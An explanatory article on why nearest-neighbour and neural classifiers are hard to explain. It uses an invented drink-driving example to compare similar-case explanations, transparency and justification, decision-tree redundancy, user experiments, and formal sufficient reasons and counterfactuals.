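# Why case-based and neural classifiers are hard to explain, and what similar examples leave out

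## How case-based and neural classifiers reach a label

A classifier is a program that assigns an item one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a driver who has been drinking as over or under the legal limit. A case-based classifier compares the new item, called the query, with a collection of labelled past examples, called the case base. A neural network passes the query through a series of numerical transformations whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Developers often explain both kinds of classifier by showing the user a past example that resembles the query.

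Suppose a system takes a driver's weight, her last meal and the number of units of alcohol she drank, and labels her "over the limit". Beside the label it shows an earlier driver of about the same weight who drank about as much and failed his breath test. She now knows that someone like her was over the limit, but not why he counts as similar or whether an equally similar driver passed. Cummins and Bridge (2006) begin with nearly the same example in *KLEOR*, a paper on choosing which past case to show, but with a friend in a bar in place of the system. They want to convince the user that the label is right (justification) and leave aside how the system found it (transparency). Whether a similar case can do either depends on how the system produced the label.

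### The nearest-neighbour classifier

The standard case-based classifier is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in their tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, divide its work into two stages: find the k stored cases closest to the query, then settle the query's label from theirs. The first stage needs a similarity measure, a function that scores how alike two items are. Cummins and Bridge use a weighted average:

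$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Q)=\frac{\sum_{a} w_a \cdot \mathrm{sim}_a(X_a,Q_a)}{\sum_{a} w_a}$$

Here X is a stored case, Q is the query, the sums run over the features a, and w_a is the weight of feature a. For a numeric feature, sim_a is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature such as the last meal, sim_a is 1 if the values match and 0 if they do not. The total lies between 0 and 1. Cunningham and Delany write the same idea as a distance, a weighted sum of per-feature differences. If the features are scaled from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, their distance is 1 minus the similarity.

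An invented case base of five drivers is enough to run the whole procedure. The query is a driver who weighs 80 kg, drank 9 units of alcohol and ate lunch. Body weight has a range of 60 kg and alcohol has a range of 20 units. The designer has given alcohol a weight of 2 and the other two features a weight of 1.

| Driver | Body weight | Units | Meal | Breath test | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
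| A | 74 kg | 10 | Lunch | Over | 0.95 |
| B | 92 kg | 8 | Lunch | Under | 0.925 |
| C | 62 kg | 11 | Lunch | Over | 0.875 |
| D | 80 kg | 3 | None | Under | 0.60 |
| E | 98 kg | 16 | Snack | Over | 0.50 |

Driver A differs from the query by 6 kg out of 60 in body weight, a similarity of 0.9, and by 1 unit out of 20 in alcohol, a similarity of 0.95. The meals match, so their similarity is 1. Alcohol has a weight of 2 and the other features 1, so the weighted sum is 2 × 0.95 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.8. Dividing by the total weight of 4 gives an overall similarity of 0.95.

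With k = 3, the classifier retrieves A, B and C. Two of them were over the limit and one was under, so a majority vote labels the query "over". Cummins and Bridge weight each neighbour's vote by its similarity to the query, which gives 1.825 for "over" and 0.925 for "under". Cunningham and Delany also describe weighting votes by the inverse of the distance, which gives about 28 for "over" and 13 for "under". All the rules agree here, but they can disagree. Cummins and Bridge discuss a query with two neighbours of one label, each at similarity 0.4, and a third neighbour of the other label at 0.75. The plain majority is two to one, but the weighted totals are 0.8 and 0.75, and they call such a classification uncertain.

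*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes the second stage as an election in which the k nearest cases have equal votes and every other case has none. Driver D therefore has no influence on this query, and would still have none if its similarity were 0.87. A related method, the kernel classifier, replaces this cut-off with votes that depend on each case's distance. A plain majority vote cannot tie when there are two labels and k is odd. If a tie does occur, some definitions, such as the one in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026), have the classifier abstain.

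### Case-based reasoning beyond the vote

k-NN is the barest member of a larger family. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, set out the four-step cycle that the field still uses:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

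*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) still treats this cycle as the conventional framework and applies it to an agent built on a language model.

Full case-based reasoning differs most from k-NN in the second step. In simple classification, the system copies the retrieved label and ignores the differences between the two cases, which Aamodt and Plaza call a trivial type of reuse. Other systems have to adapt the old solution because the differences matter. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored each diagnosis with a causal explanation. For a new patient, it found a similar earlier patient and rewrote that patient's explanation using rules for handling the differences between the two. A second kind of adaptation replays the method that produced the old solution, step by step, on the new problem.

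Revision usually happens partly outside the system, because somebody has to try the solution in the world, and in medicine the result may take months to arrive. CHEF, which planned cooking recipes, tested its plans on an internal model instead. When a plan failed, it used causal knowledge to identify the cause, then added steps to prevent the failure. In the drink-driving example, revision would mean breathalysing the driver, and retention would mean adding her to the case base with the measured result, so that she could be a neighbour for the next query.

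A case in these systems holds more than a row of the table above. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) defines a case as a problem, a solution and the result of applying that solution. Aamodt and Plaza deny that a list of feature values with a class attached is a typical case. Most work on explaining case-based classifiers nevertheless concerns simple systems, which retrieve cases and take a vote among their labels.

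### From input to label in a neural network

A neural network can start from the same description of the driver, written as a list of numbers. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the older and simpler kind, the multilayer perceptron, which typically has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. Each hidden node multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a non-linear function. Each weight belongs to a connection between two nodes, and a single input feature has many weights, whereas the similarity formula has one per feature. The hidden layer's output is a list of numbers called the network's latent representation of the driver.

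Deep networks stack many such layers and can take in images or video. Their latent representation usually means the output of the last layer before the labels. In ResNet-18, an image network that *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) uses to classify malicious software, this output is a list of 512 numbers. Training does not require any of these numbers to match a property that a person would recognise or could name.

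In the final, simpler stage, the network computes a class score for each possible label by multiplying the latent numbers by another set of weights, then adding up the results and a bias. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The network outputs the label with the highest score.

Suppose the latent representation of the driver is two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and that the score for "over" is their sum, while the score for "under" is the second number alone. The scores are then 2.0 and 0.5, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, and the label is "over". The second number adds the same amount to both scores, so the label depends entirely on the first. To find out what the first number represents, one would have to go back through the earlier layers.

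Training sets all the weights. As *Fix your classifier* (2018) describes, the network processes a labelled example, and the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Back-propagation then calculates how the loss changes with each weight, which shows which way to adjust it. The program repeats this over the training set many times. Each example shifts the weights a little, and later examples shift them again.

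### What becomes of the training examples

k-NN keeps its training examples and uses them again for every query, which is why Cunningham and Delany list "lazy learning" and "memory-based classification" among its names. An ordinary neural network needs its examples only during training. Afterwards, what it has learned is "stored as network weights" (*Introspective Learning*, 2022), so deleting the training set would not change its predictions.

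Deleting one case can immediately change the label a case-based classifier gives. If driver C is removed from the table, driver D moves into third place, and the vote on the same query switches to two to one for "under the limit". Deleting C's record from the training set of a finished network has no effect until the network is retrained, and even then the effect is hard to predict.

So a similar case plays a different role for each kind of classifier. In k-NN, driver A is one of the inputs to the vote that decides the label. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) puts similar cases beside the output of a neural network that predicted blood-alcohol content as a number instead of a label. For a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted 26. The explanation system displayed a 70 kg man from the training data who had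 drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and measured 21. The network did not use his record when it computed the 26. A separate nearest-neighbour search found him, so the method works only if the developers have kept the training data.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Developers of k-NN systems often delete cases to save time or remove errors. Condensed nearest neighbour, an old technique that Cunningham and Delany describe, adds a case only if the cases kept so far would misclassify it, so a k-NN classifier may have discarded many of its original examples. Some recent neural networks also use examples at prediction time. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a prior-data fitted network as one that receives the labelled examples together with the query and outputs a label in a single pass, without training on that dataset. The best known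 is TabPFN, which gets its general training from synthetic datasets. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) tested it on soil data.

*Localized TabICLv2* (Guta, 2026) makes a network of this type even more like k-NN. For each query, the modified network retrieves only the k nearest training examples, and after some further training it keeps 98.64% of the accuracy that the network reaches with the full training set. But it measures distance between latent representations, so the formula with one weight per feature does not describe which examples it will pick.

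### The decision boundary

Every possible driver can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. A classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Cummins and Bridge first describe this boundary as a flat sheet between drivers over the limit and those under it, then note that real regions can have hollows or consist of separate pieces.

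k-NN stores no boundary, but one can find points on it by changing the query and watching the vote. Keep the query's weight and meal fixed and reduce the alcohol from 9 units. The label stays "over" until 3.5 units, where driver D overtakes driver C for third place and the majority turns. On the way, below 8.5 units, driver B becomes the nearest of all. Between 3.5 and 8.5 units, then, the single most similar driver was under the limit while the classifier's label is "over", because A and C together outvote him. The position of the boundary depends on the stored cases, the feature weights and k, and a change to any of them can move it.

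In a network with two labels, the boundary is the set of inputs for which the two class scores are equal. In the example above, the scores are equal when the first latent number is zero. The boundary is flat in the space of latent representations because each score is a weighted sum. The earlier layers are non-linear, so it can bend in complicated ways in the space of actual drivers.

### One prediction or the whole model

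An explanation can cover the label given to one driver or the classifier's behaviour over all drivers. Nugent and Cunningham describe the usual way to explain a neural network's overall behaviour. Developers query the network on as many inputs as they like, then train something readable, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, to reproduce its answers. But a tree's answers tend to differ from the network's unless the tree grows too large to follow. They cite Domingos, who tried this in 1998 on a combination of several models and found that the readable substitute kept only 60% of the improvement gained by combining them.

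To explain a single prediction, their own system changes the query's feature values one at a time, records the network's prediction for each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, with the versions closest to the query counting most. The coefficients indicate how sensitive the prediction is to each feature near this query. The system uses them as feature weights when it searches for a similar case to display.

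The two kinds of explanation can differ for the same network. For the man who had drunk 9.9 units, the system ranked the amount of alcohol first, followed by the duration of drinking, gender, body weight and meal. For another man, who had drunk nothing, it listed only the amount, because at zero units neither his weight nor his meal affected the prediction. A single ranking of features for the whole network would have had to give body weight some importance, which would have been wrong for the second man.

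## Why a model whose workings are visible may still not explain its answers

Researchers have traditionally considered k-NN self-explanatory because it can show the cases behind each label. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) call this view "overly simplistic" in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, since it holds only if people can understand the cases and their features. But even a user who understands all of them may know how the system reached its answer without knowing why she should believe it.

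### What a user may want from an explanation

Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008), in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, list five goals that an explanation can serve. Cassens and Aamodt had first set them out with Frode Sørmo in 2005. Applied to the drink-driving example, they are:

- Transparency: how the system reached its answer. The driver sees the similarity scores and the votes.
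- Justification: why the answer is a good one. She gets a reason to think that she really is over the limit.
- Relevance: why the system asks a question, for example about her last meal. McSherry (2005) explains a recommender system's questions by how well the answers separate the competing cases.
- Conceptualisation: what a term means, such as "unit of alcohol".
- Learning: what the user can find out about the subject itself, which matters mostly in tutoring systems.

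*Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (Gates and Leake) treats transparency and justification as the two fundamental goals of explanation. Transparency can help developers find faults and may also foster trust. According to *myEACBR* (Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen), transparency typically serves experts, while justification typically serves non-experts. A trace, or record of the system's reasoning steps, does not always satisfy a user, and Kofod-Petersen and colleagues warn that it can even be counterproductive.

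For the driver who weighs 80 kg, drank 9 units and ate lunch, the trace of the prediction consists of her similarity to each of the five stored drivers and the vote of the nearest three. Given the feature weights and ranges, she could redo every step herself, so the trace fully meets the goal of transparency.

Suppose she had skipped lunch and everything else stayed the same. Driver D, who drank 3 units and had no meal, rises from fourth place to first with a similarity of 0.85. A and B follow at 0.70 and 0.675, and the vote becomes two to one for "under". Her original label therefore depended on her having eaten. This is backwards, because food slows the absorption of alcohol, so skipping lunch should, if anything, count against her. The original trace was complete and correct, but it gave her no reason to believe the label, and the result without lunch casts doubt on the whole method.

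People can also justify a model's answer without seeing how the model works. A doctor who knows what 9 units do in an 80 kg body could defend the label without knowing what kind of program produced it.

Software that offers to justify an answer sometimes shows more of the trace instead. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues describe CREEK, a program that recognises situations on a hospital ward by matching them with stored ones. To justify a match between a situation at 10:02 and another at 10:40, CREEK shows that the two times are 95% similar, based on a range of 09:50 to 16:10. The user learns where the number comes from, but not why the time of day should help to identify what is happening on a ward. The number is also slightly odd, because the range formula used above for body weight would make times 38 minutes apart in a span of 380 minutes 90% similar. CREEK stores clock times as whole numbers,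 which Kofod-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge is incorrect but consider good enough for matching.

In one test, the myEACBR plug-in compared a planned dinner with a past one and found them 75% similar, based on 100% similarity for the person eating and 50% for the price. Its "justification" button opens a more detailed comparison and a note that the total is a weighted sum, but neither explains why the price should count as much as the person. Lillehaug and colleagues acknowledge that these displays aim at transparency, and they did not formally test them.

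### Three senses of a transparent model

Even transparency can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he separated three senses in which a model might be transparent:

1. It is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
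2. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
3. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that training will arrive at a unique solution.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models along these lines, and still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

A person can simulate k-NN only if the case base is small. Working through five drivers takes a few minutes with a pencil, but with 10,000 cases of 500 features each, a single prediction takes 5 million feature comparisons. Large decision trees are easier to simulate because a prediction follows only one path through the tree, so Lipton suggests judging a model's total size separately from the work that one prediction takes. Plain k-NN compares the query with every stored case, so that work grows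 with the size of the case base.

A neural network can be small enough to simulate too. Here is a complete one, invented to produce the latent numbers 1.5 and 0.5 from the earlier example:

$$h_1 = g(0.3U - 0.015W), \qquad h_2 = g(0.1U + 0.01W - 1.2M)$$

$$\text{score(over)} = h_1 + h_2, \qquad \text{score(under)} = h_2$$

W is the driver's weight in kilograms, U is the number of units, and M is 1 if she ate a meal and 0 if she did not. The function g leaves positive numbers unchanged and divides negative ones by ten. The network has 14 parameters, including the weights and biases that are zero. The table of five drivers holds 15 feature values and five labels, not counting the feature weights and k. By this measure, the network is the simpler model. Lipton likewise argues that deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

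The network's published weights don't readily show which inputs matter. The largest is the 1.2 attached to the meal, yet the meal cannot affect the label, because it enters only h₂, which cancels out as before. The label is "over" exactly when h₁ is positive, meaning more than one unit for every 20 kg of body weight, or more than 4 units for this driver. Finding that rule from the 14 numbers takes algebra. A network with millions of weights rarely reduces to such a short rule, and publishing its weights lets readers do little more than repeat the calculation.

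k-NN does better on decomposability, at least with features like these. A weight of 2 on alcohol means that alcohol counts twice as much as body weight, and anyone can understand that and argue with it. The advantage disappears if the features are single pixels or anonymous codes. Lipton also warns that a weight with an obvious meaning may be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the features include old age and infancy. The hidden weights of a neural network usually have no such meaning, although its inputs often do, because networks can work from raw data. Linear models may need heavily engineered features to match their accuracy.

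k-NN also does better on algorithmic transparency as Lipton defines it. Basic k-NN has nothing to train, and the same cases, feature weights and k always give the same classifier. Nobody can guarantee that a deep network will train successfully on a new problem. Later surveys use the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts k-NN as algorithmically transparent because its prediction procedure is clear, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* requires the mathematical process from input to output to be open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights could meet that second requirement however large it was.

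The surveys also disagree with Lipton on how the senses relate. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is always decomposable. If simulating a model means only doing its arithmetic, the 14-parameter network is a counterexample, since a person can calculate h₂ without knowing what it stands for.

### Why this label rather than the other

Most people do not want the whole calculation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes chosen from the many that contributed. They find a cause more satisfying than a probability. When people give an explanation, they fit it to what they think the listener already believes.

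Suppose the driver asks why she is over the limit when driver B was under. B ate the same meal but weighed 12 kg more and drank one unit less. These are the only differences between them, but they do not explain the classifier's label, because it would also label a new driver with exactly B's details "over". It would retrieve B at a similarity of 1, A at 0.875 and C at 0.80, and the vote would again be two to one. The correct answer is that A and C outvote B in both cases, which gives her no information about alcohol.

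The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a well-known example of true information that explains nothing. A man regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so a general law covers the case, but he would have avoided it without them. Lunch is like the pills in the 14-parameter network. The driver ate lunch and the network received it as an input, but the label would have been the same if she had not eaten. With the k-NN classifier, skipping lunch would have changed the label. The description "80 kg, 9 units, lunch, over the limit" is accurate for both classifiers, but it does not show which of the facts made a difference.

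Barceló and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier of handwritten digits. It labels an image "4" because the most similar training image is a 4, but that similarity does not show which of the image's 784 pixels matter. To explain why the label is 4 and not 9, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the classifier label it 9, and found that it took 13 pixels.

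### Decision trees with conditions that do not matter

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an item, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a label. The usual explanation of a prediction is the path, the list of test results that led to the label. Paths tend to be short and readable, which is why decision trees are the standard example of an interpretable model.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue that decision trees do not deserve their reputation for being interpretable, if that means giving succinct explanations. Suppose an email filter marks a message as spam if it contains a scam link or comes from a blocked address. A tree for this rule might check for the link first. A message from a blocked address with no scam link then has the path "no scam link, blocked address, therefore spam",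 even though the blocked address alone is enough to make it spam. If the tree checks the address first, the path for a message with a scam link from an unblocked address includes the address, which is also redundant.

The redundancy can grow without limit. If any one of 100 warning signs is enough to mark a message as spam, then whatever order the tree tests them in, a message with only the last sign tested gets a path of 100 conditions, 99 of them irrelevant. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, every decision tree must have paths arbitrarily longer than the explanation they contain. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy. In experiments, they found redundant conditions in trees from several learning algorithms and in a wide range of published trees. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already found irrelevant conditions in irreducible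 trees, so pruning does not necessarily remove them.

Both papers give algorithms that remove the redundant conditions from a path and leave a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the label. The algorithms took negligible time to run, or at worst about as long as learning the tree. Readers still need them, because they cannot be expected to spot the irrelevant conditions by eye.

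### Whether seeing the model helps people use it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's workings. They ran four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

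The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two saw a model with eight. For each model, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw only the predictions. The fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

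People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more inclined to follow those predictions. Their own estimates were about as far from the model's as those of people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants' estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

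The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and so overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but the estimates of those who saw the coefficients were further from the actual sale price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results.

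In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw any model, and those who then saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting mistakes than those who didn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers on screen had distracted people in the earlier experiments from the odd combination of rooms, and that thinking about each apartment first prevented this. They tested the idea on 800 more people by warning half of them that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one.

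So the harm is real but avoidable, and it seems to come from overload. The experiments tested only members of the public, on one task with one type of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts, or classification tasks, might give different results. The experiments do establish that people who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

### The argument for interpretable models

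None of this shows that opaque models with explanations added afterwards are better. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can follow, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. If an added explanation matched the opaque model on every input, people could use the explanation in place of the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful features. Gates and Leake call the arguments for directly building interpretable systems "strong", and see an opportunity there for case-based reasoning.

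Domingos's readable substitute for a combination of models lost part of the combination's advantage. This supports her point about added explanations and suggests that making a model readable can reduce its accuracy, at least in such cases. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones, and in their own experiment the two-feature model was nearly as accurate as the eight-feature one.

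The researchers also give reasons to want a visible model, even though theirs did not improve people's decisions. A court may need to check that a model does not use race or a proxy for it. The researchers relied on transparency themselves when they designed the experiment, since they could see from the bathroom coefficient which apartments the model would overprice. People with time to study a model can find faults that people using it miss. The lunch problem in the k-NN example is easy to find for the same reason.

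Lipton describes a medical model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the hospital's records, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that was saving them. Someone who can read the model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and ask why. Showing similar past patients would not have exposed the problem, because many of them would have had asthma and survived, which would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

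Lipton warns that explanations added afterwards can be plausible but misleading, particularly if developers tune them to satisfy users. He also warns against giving up predictive power too readily, since a less accurate model that doctors trust may be worse for patients in the long run. Rudin's approach is hard to apply to images because a single pixel means little by itself, so she and her colleagues developed prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images.

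## What a formal definition of explanation requires

Deciding whether a similar case explains a label requires a definition of explanation. Researchers in formal explainability, a field that draws on logic, use two. One is the sufficient reason, which Izza and colleagues extract from decision trees. The other is the counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the query that gets a different label.

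### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Let f be the classifier, x the query and x_i the value of its i-th feature. Barceló and colleagues call a set X of features a sufficient reason for the label of x if

$$f(y)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } y \text{ such that } y_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in X.$$

The label stays the same as long as the features in X keep the query's values, however the other features change. Such an X is also called an abductive explanation.

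The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, because only the query itself agrees with the query on every feature. That reason is useless, so the aim is to find shorter ones. A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. It is minimum if no sufficient reason has fewer features. Every minimum reason is minimal, but a minimal reason may have more features than a minimum one. The terms vary between papers. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) reserves "sufficient reason" for the minimal ones.

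A counterfactual explanation is an input y with

$$f(y)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,y)\le \ell,$$

where d is a distance and ℓ is the largest change allowed. Usually the closest such input is the most useful. Any counterfactual has to change at least one feature in every sufficient reason. If it left some reason untouched, it would agree with the query on that reason and would have to keep the label.

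The k-NN example and the 14-parameter network both give the label "over" to the driver who weighs 80 kg, drank 9 units and ate lunch, but for different reasons. In the k-NN example, if the units and the meal stay fixed, the three drivers nearest to her are A, B and C whatever she weighs, and two of those three were over the limit. So "9 units and lunch" is a sufficient reason for the label. It is also the only minimal one, because skipping lunch changes the label to "under", and so does drinking only 3 units. The network labels a driver "over" if she drank more than one unit for every 20 kg she weighs, so its only minimal reason is "80 kg and 9 units".

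For the k-NN classifier, the same driver with 3.4 units and the same driver without lunch are both counterfactuals. Each changes one feature, so they are equally close to the query if distance is the number of features changed. By the classifier's own similarity measure, the driver with 3.4 units is closer (0.86) than the driver without lunch (0.75). The closest counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of distance.

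### An example with three features

Barceló and colleagues show the difference between minimal and minimum using a classifier with three binary features. The case base contains all eight possible inputs, of which 011, 101 and 111 are positive and the other five are negative. With k = 1 and distance measured by the number of features that differ, each input is its own nearest case and takes that case's label. The query is 000, which is negative.

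| Features held at 0 | Inputs that agree with the query on them | Positive inputs among these | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | None | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 000, 001 | None | Yes |
| 1 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 011 | No |
| 2 | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 101 | No |
| None | All eight | 011, 101, 111 | No |

Feature 3 is a sufficient reason by itself. Features 1 and 2 together are another, and neither feature is enough alone. Both reasons are therefore minimal, but only {feature 3} is minimum. The closest counterfactuals are 011 and 101, each two changes away. Each changes feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so it changes a feature in each reason.

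The nearest case to the query is the stored copy of 000. It matches the query exactly and has the right label, but it reveals neither reason. Suppose a second case base labelled an input positive when feature 1 was 1 and negative otherwise. The query 000 would retrieve the same case with the same label, but the only minimal reason would be {feature 1}. A user who saw only the retrieved case could not tell the two classifiers apart.

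### What a list of neighbours guarantees

A list of cases is not a set of features, so it cannot be a sufficient reason in the sense above. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, start from a broader definition. An abductive explanation is any condition φ that the query meets and that forces the label c on every input that meets it:

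$$\text{for every input } y:\quad \varphi(y)\Rightarrow f(y)=c.$$

For a sufficient reason, φ lists the query's values for the features in X. But φ could also be "the three nearest stored drivers are A, B and C". The query meets this condition. If the classifier takes a plain majority vote with k = 3, it labels any driver who meets the condition "over", because A and C were over the limit. So all k neighbours and their labels entail the query's label if we also state that these neighbours are the nearest.

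The explanation relies mostly on the claim that these three cases are the nearest. With five drivers, the claim means that D and E are farther away. With 10,000 cases, it would mean that 9,997 cases the user never sees are farther away. The claim also depends on the feature weights, and the driver can't tell from it why these three are the nearest. When she sees that driver A weighed 74 kg, close to her own 80 kg, she may well conclude that her body weight helped to decide the label, although she would have got the same label at any body weight.

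The list can be slightly shorter. Barceló and colleagues describe a ball that grows around the query until it contains (k+1)/2 cases with the same label, and the query gets that label. With k = 3, two cases are enough. The records of A and C, plus the claim that at most one driver closer than C was under the limit, entail "over" without B's record.

One of the three nearest neighbours does not entail the classifier's answer, even if the user knows that it is the nearest, because the other two can outvote it. For example, A and C outvote B when the driver has drunk a little less. If the classifier weights votes by similarity, even all three labels do not entail the answer without the similarity scores, because one close neighbour can outweigh two distant ones.

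The complete list with all its scores does not by itself entail a neural network's label, because the network does not use the list. If the driver skips lunch, two of her three nearest neighbours are drivers who were under the limit, but the 14-parameter network still labels her "over".

Getting from the cases to the network's label requires a proof that links them, such as a proof that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a displayed case. This is easy to prove for the small network. Any driver whose similarity to A is at least 0.95 drank at least 8 units and weighs at most 86 kg. At 86 kg the network's threshold is 4.3 units, so it labels all these drivers "over". The original query, with lunch, has a similarity of exactly 0.95 to A, so A's record and the proof together entail her label. But the argument doesn't use A's breath test result, so it would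 still hold if he had passed.

Such proofs require a lot of computation for large networks. Prototype networks use stored examples to reach a label, but Soria and colleagues point out that the few prototypes displayed usually do not entail that label either.

### A recommender that stops when no answer can matter

Case-based recommenders have offered a similar guarantee for two decades. McSherry (2005), in *Explanation in Recommender Systems*, describes Top Case, a program that asks for the user's preferences one at a time and looks for the most similar product. Let Q be the preferences she has given so far, and r(Q) the set of stored cases most similar to Q. The dialogue ends only when

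$$r(Q^*)=r(Q)\quad\text{for every extension } Q^* \text{ of } Q,$$

where an extension adds preferences about features she has not mentioned. It would be simpler to stop once a case reached some level of similarity, but a further answer might then have turned up a better match.

There are usually too many extensions to try them all. Top Case instead checks whether each rival case C₂ could still catch up with the leading case C₁. It cannot if

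$$\mathrm{sim}(C_2,Q)+\sum_{a\notin Q} w_a\,(1-\mathrm{sim}_a(C_1,C_2))<\mathrm{sim}(C_1,Q).$$

Here sim is the weighted sum over the features the user has mentioned, and the middle sum runs over those she has not. The rival gains most on the leader if she wants exactly what the rival offers on every remaining feature. For each of these features, the rival's score then rises by the full weight, while the leader's rises by only that weight times its similarity to the rival on that feature. The middle sum is the total difference between these gains. McSherry proves that no other answers could help the rival more, provided that the distance on each feature satisfies the triangle inequality. A case that ties with the leader must also match it on every remaining feature before the dialogue can end.

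In McSherry's example, a user searches more than 1,000 holidays for a "wandering" holiday in August. At that point, 972 other holidays could still turn out to be a better match than the current best one. She chooses the Alps, which leaves 82, and a price of 500, which leaves 10. When she adds that four people are travelling, none are left. Top Case recommends a week in a flat for 529, with a similarity of 0.80. The explanation it gives is that this holiday differs from her request only in price, and is the best match whatever transport, duration or accommodation she prefers.

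The claim is easy to check for Case 74, one of the last ten rivals, which had a similarity of 0.57 before the final answer. That answer, the number of people, has a weight of 5 out of a total of 36, so it could add at most 0.14. Among the three features left, Case 74 differs from the recommended holiday only in transport, which has a weight of 1 and could close the gap by at most 0.03. Together, these would bring Case 74 to at most 0.74, which is short of 0.80.

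The features the user has specified are thus a sufficient reason for the recommendation, with r in place of f. This reason need not be minimal, because a preference she stated at the start stays in the query even if later answers make it redundant. The rule is stricter than a classifier needs, since it requires the same case to remain the most similar. Suppose the drink-driving system knows that a driver drank 9 units and ate lunch, but not her weight. The nearest stored driver is C if she weighs less than 65 kg, A between 65 and 83 kg, and B above that. McSherry's rule would make the system ask for her weight, but a k-NN classifier with k = 3 could stop, because the label is "over" in all three ranges.

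Barceló and colleagues use much the same test for sufficient reasons when k = 1 and the distance is the sum of the differences between features. For each stored case with the opposite label, they copy its values into the input's features outside X and check whether the input's label changes. If it never does, X is a sufficient reason.

By stopping early, McSherry's method asked fewer questions than it would have by asking about every feature. On average, it asked 25% fewer on the collection of holidays and 35% fewer on a collection of personal computers. McSherry left it to later research to test whether the explanations make users more confident in the recommendations.

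### One label can have many reasons

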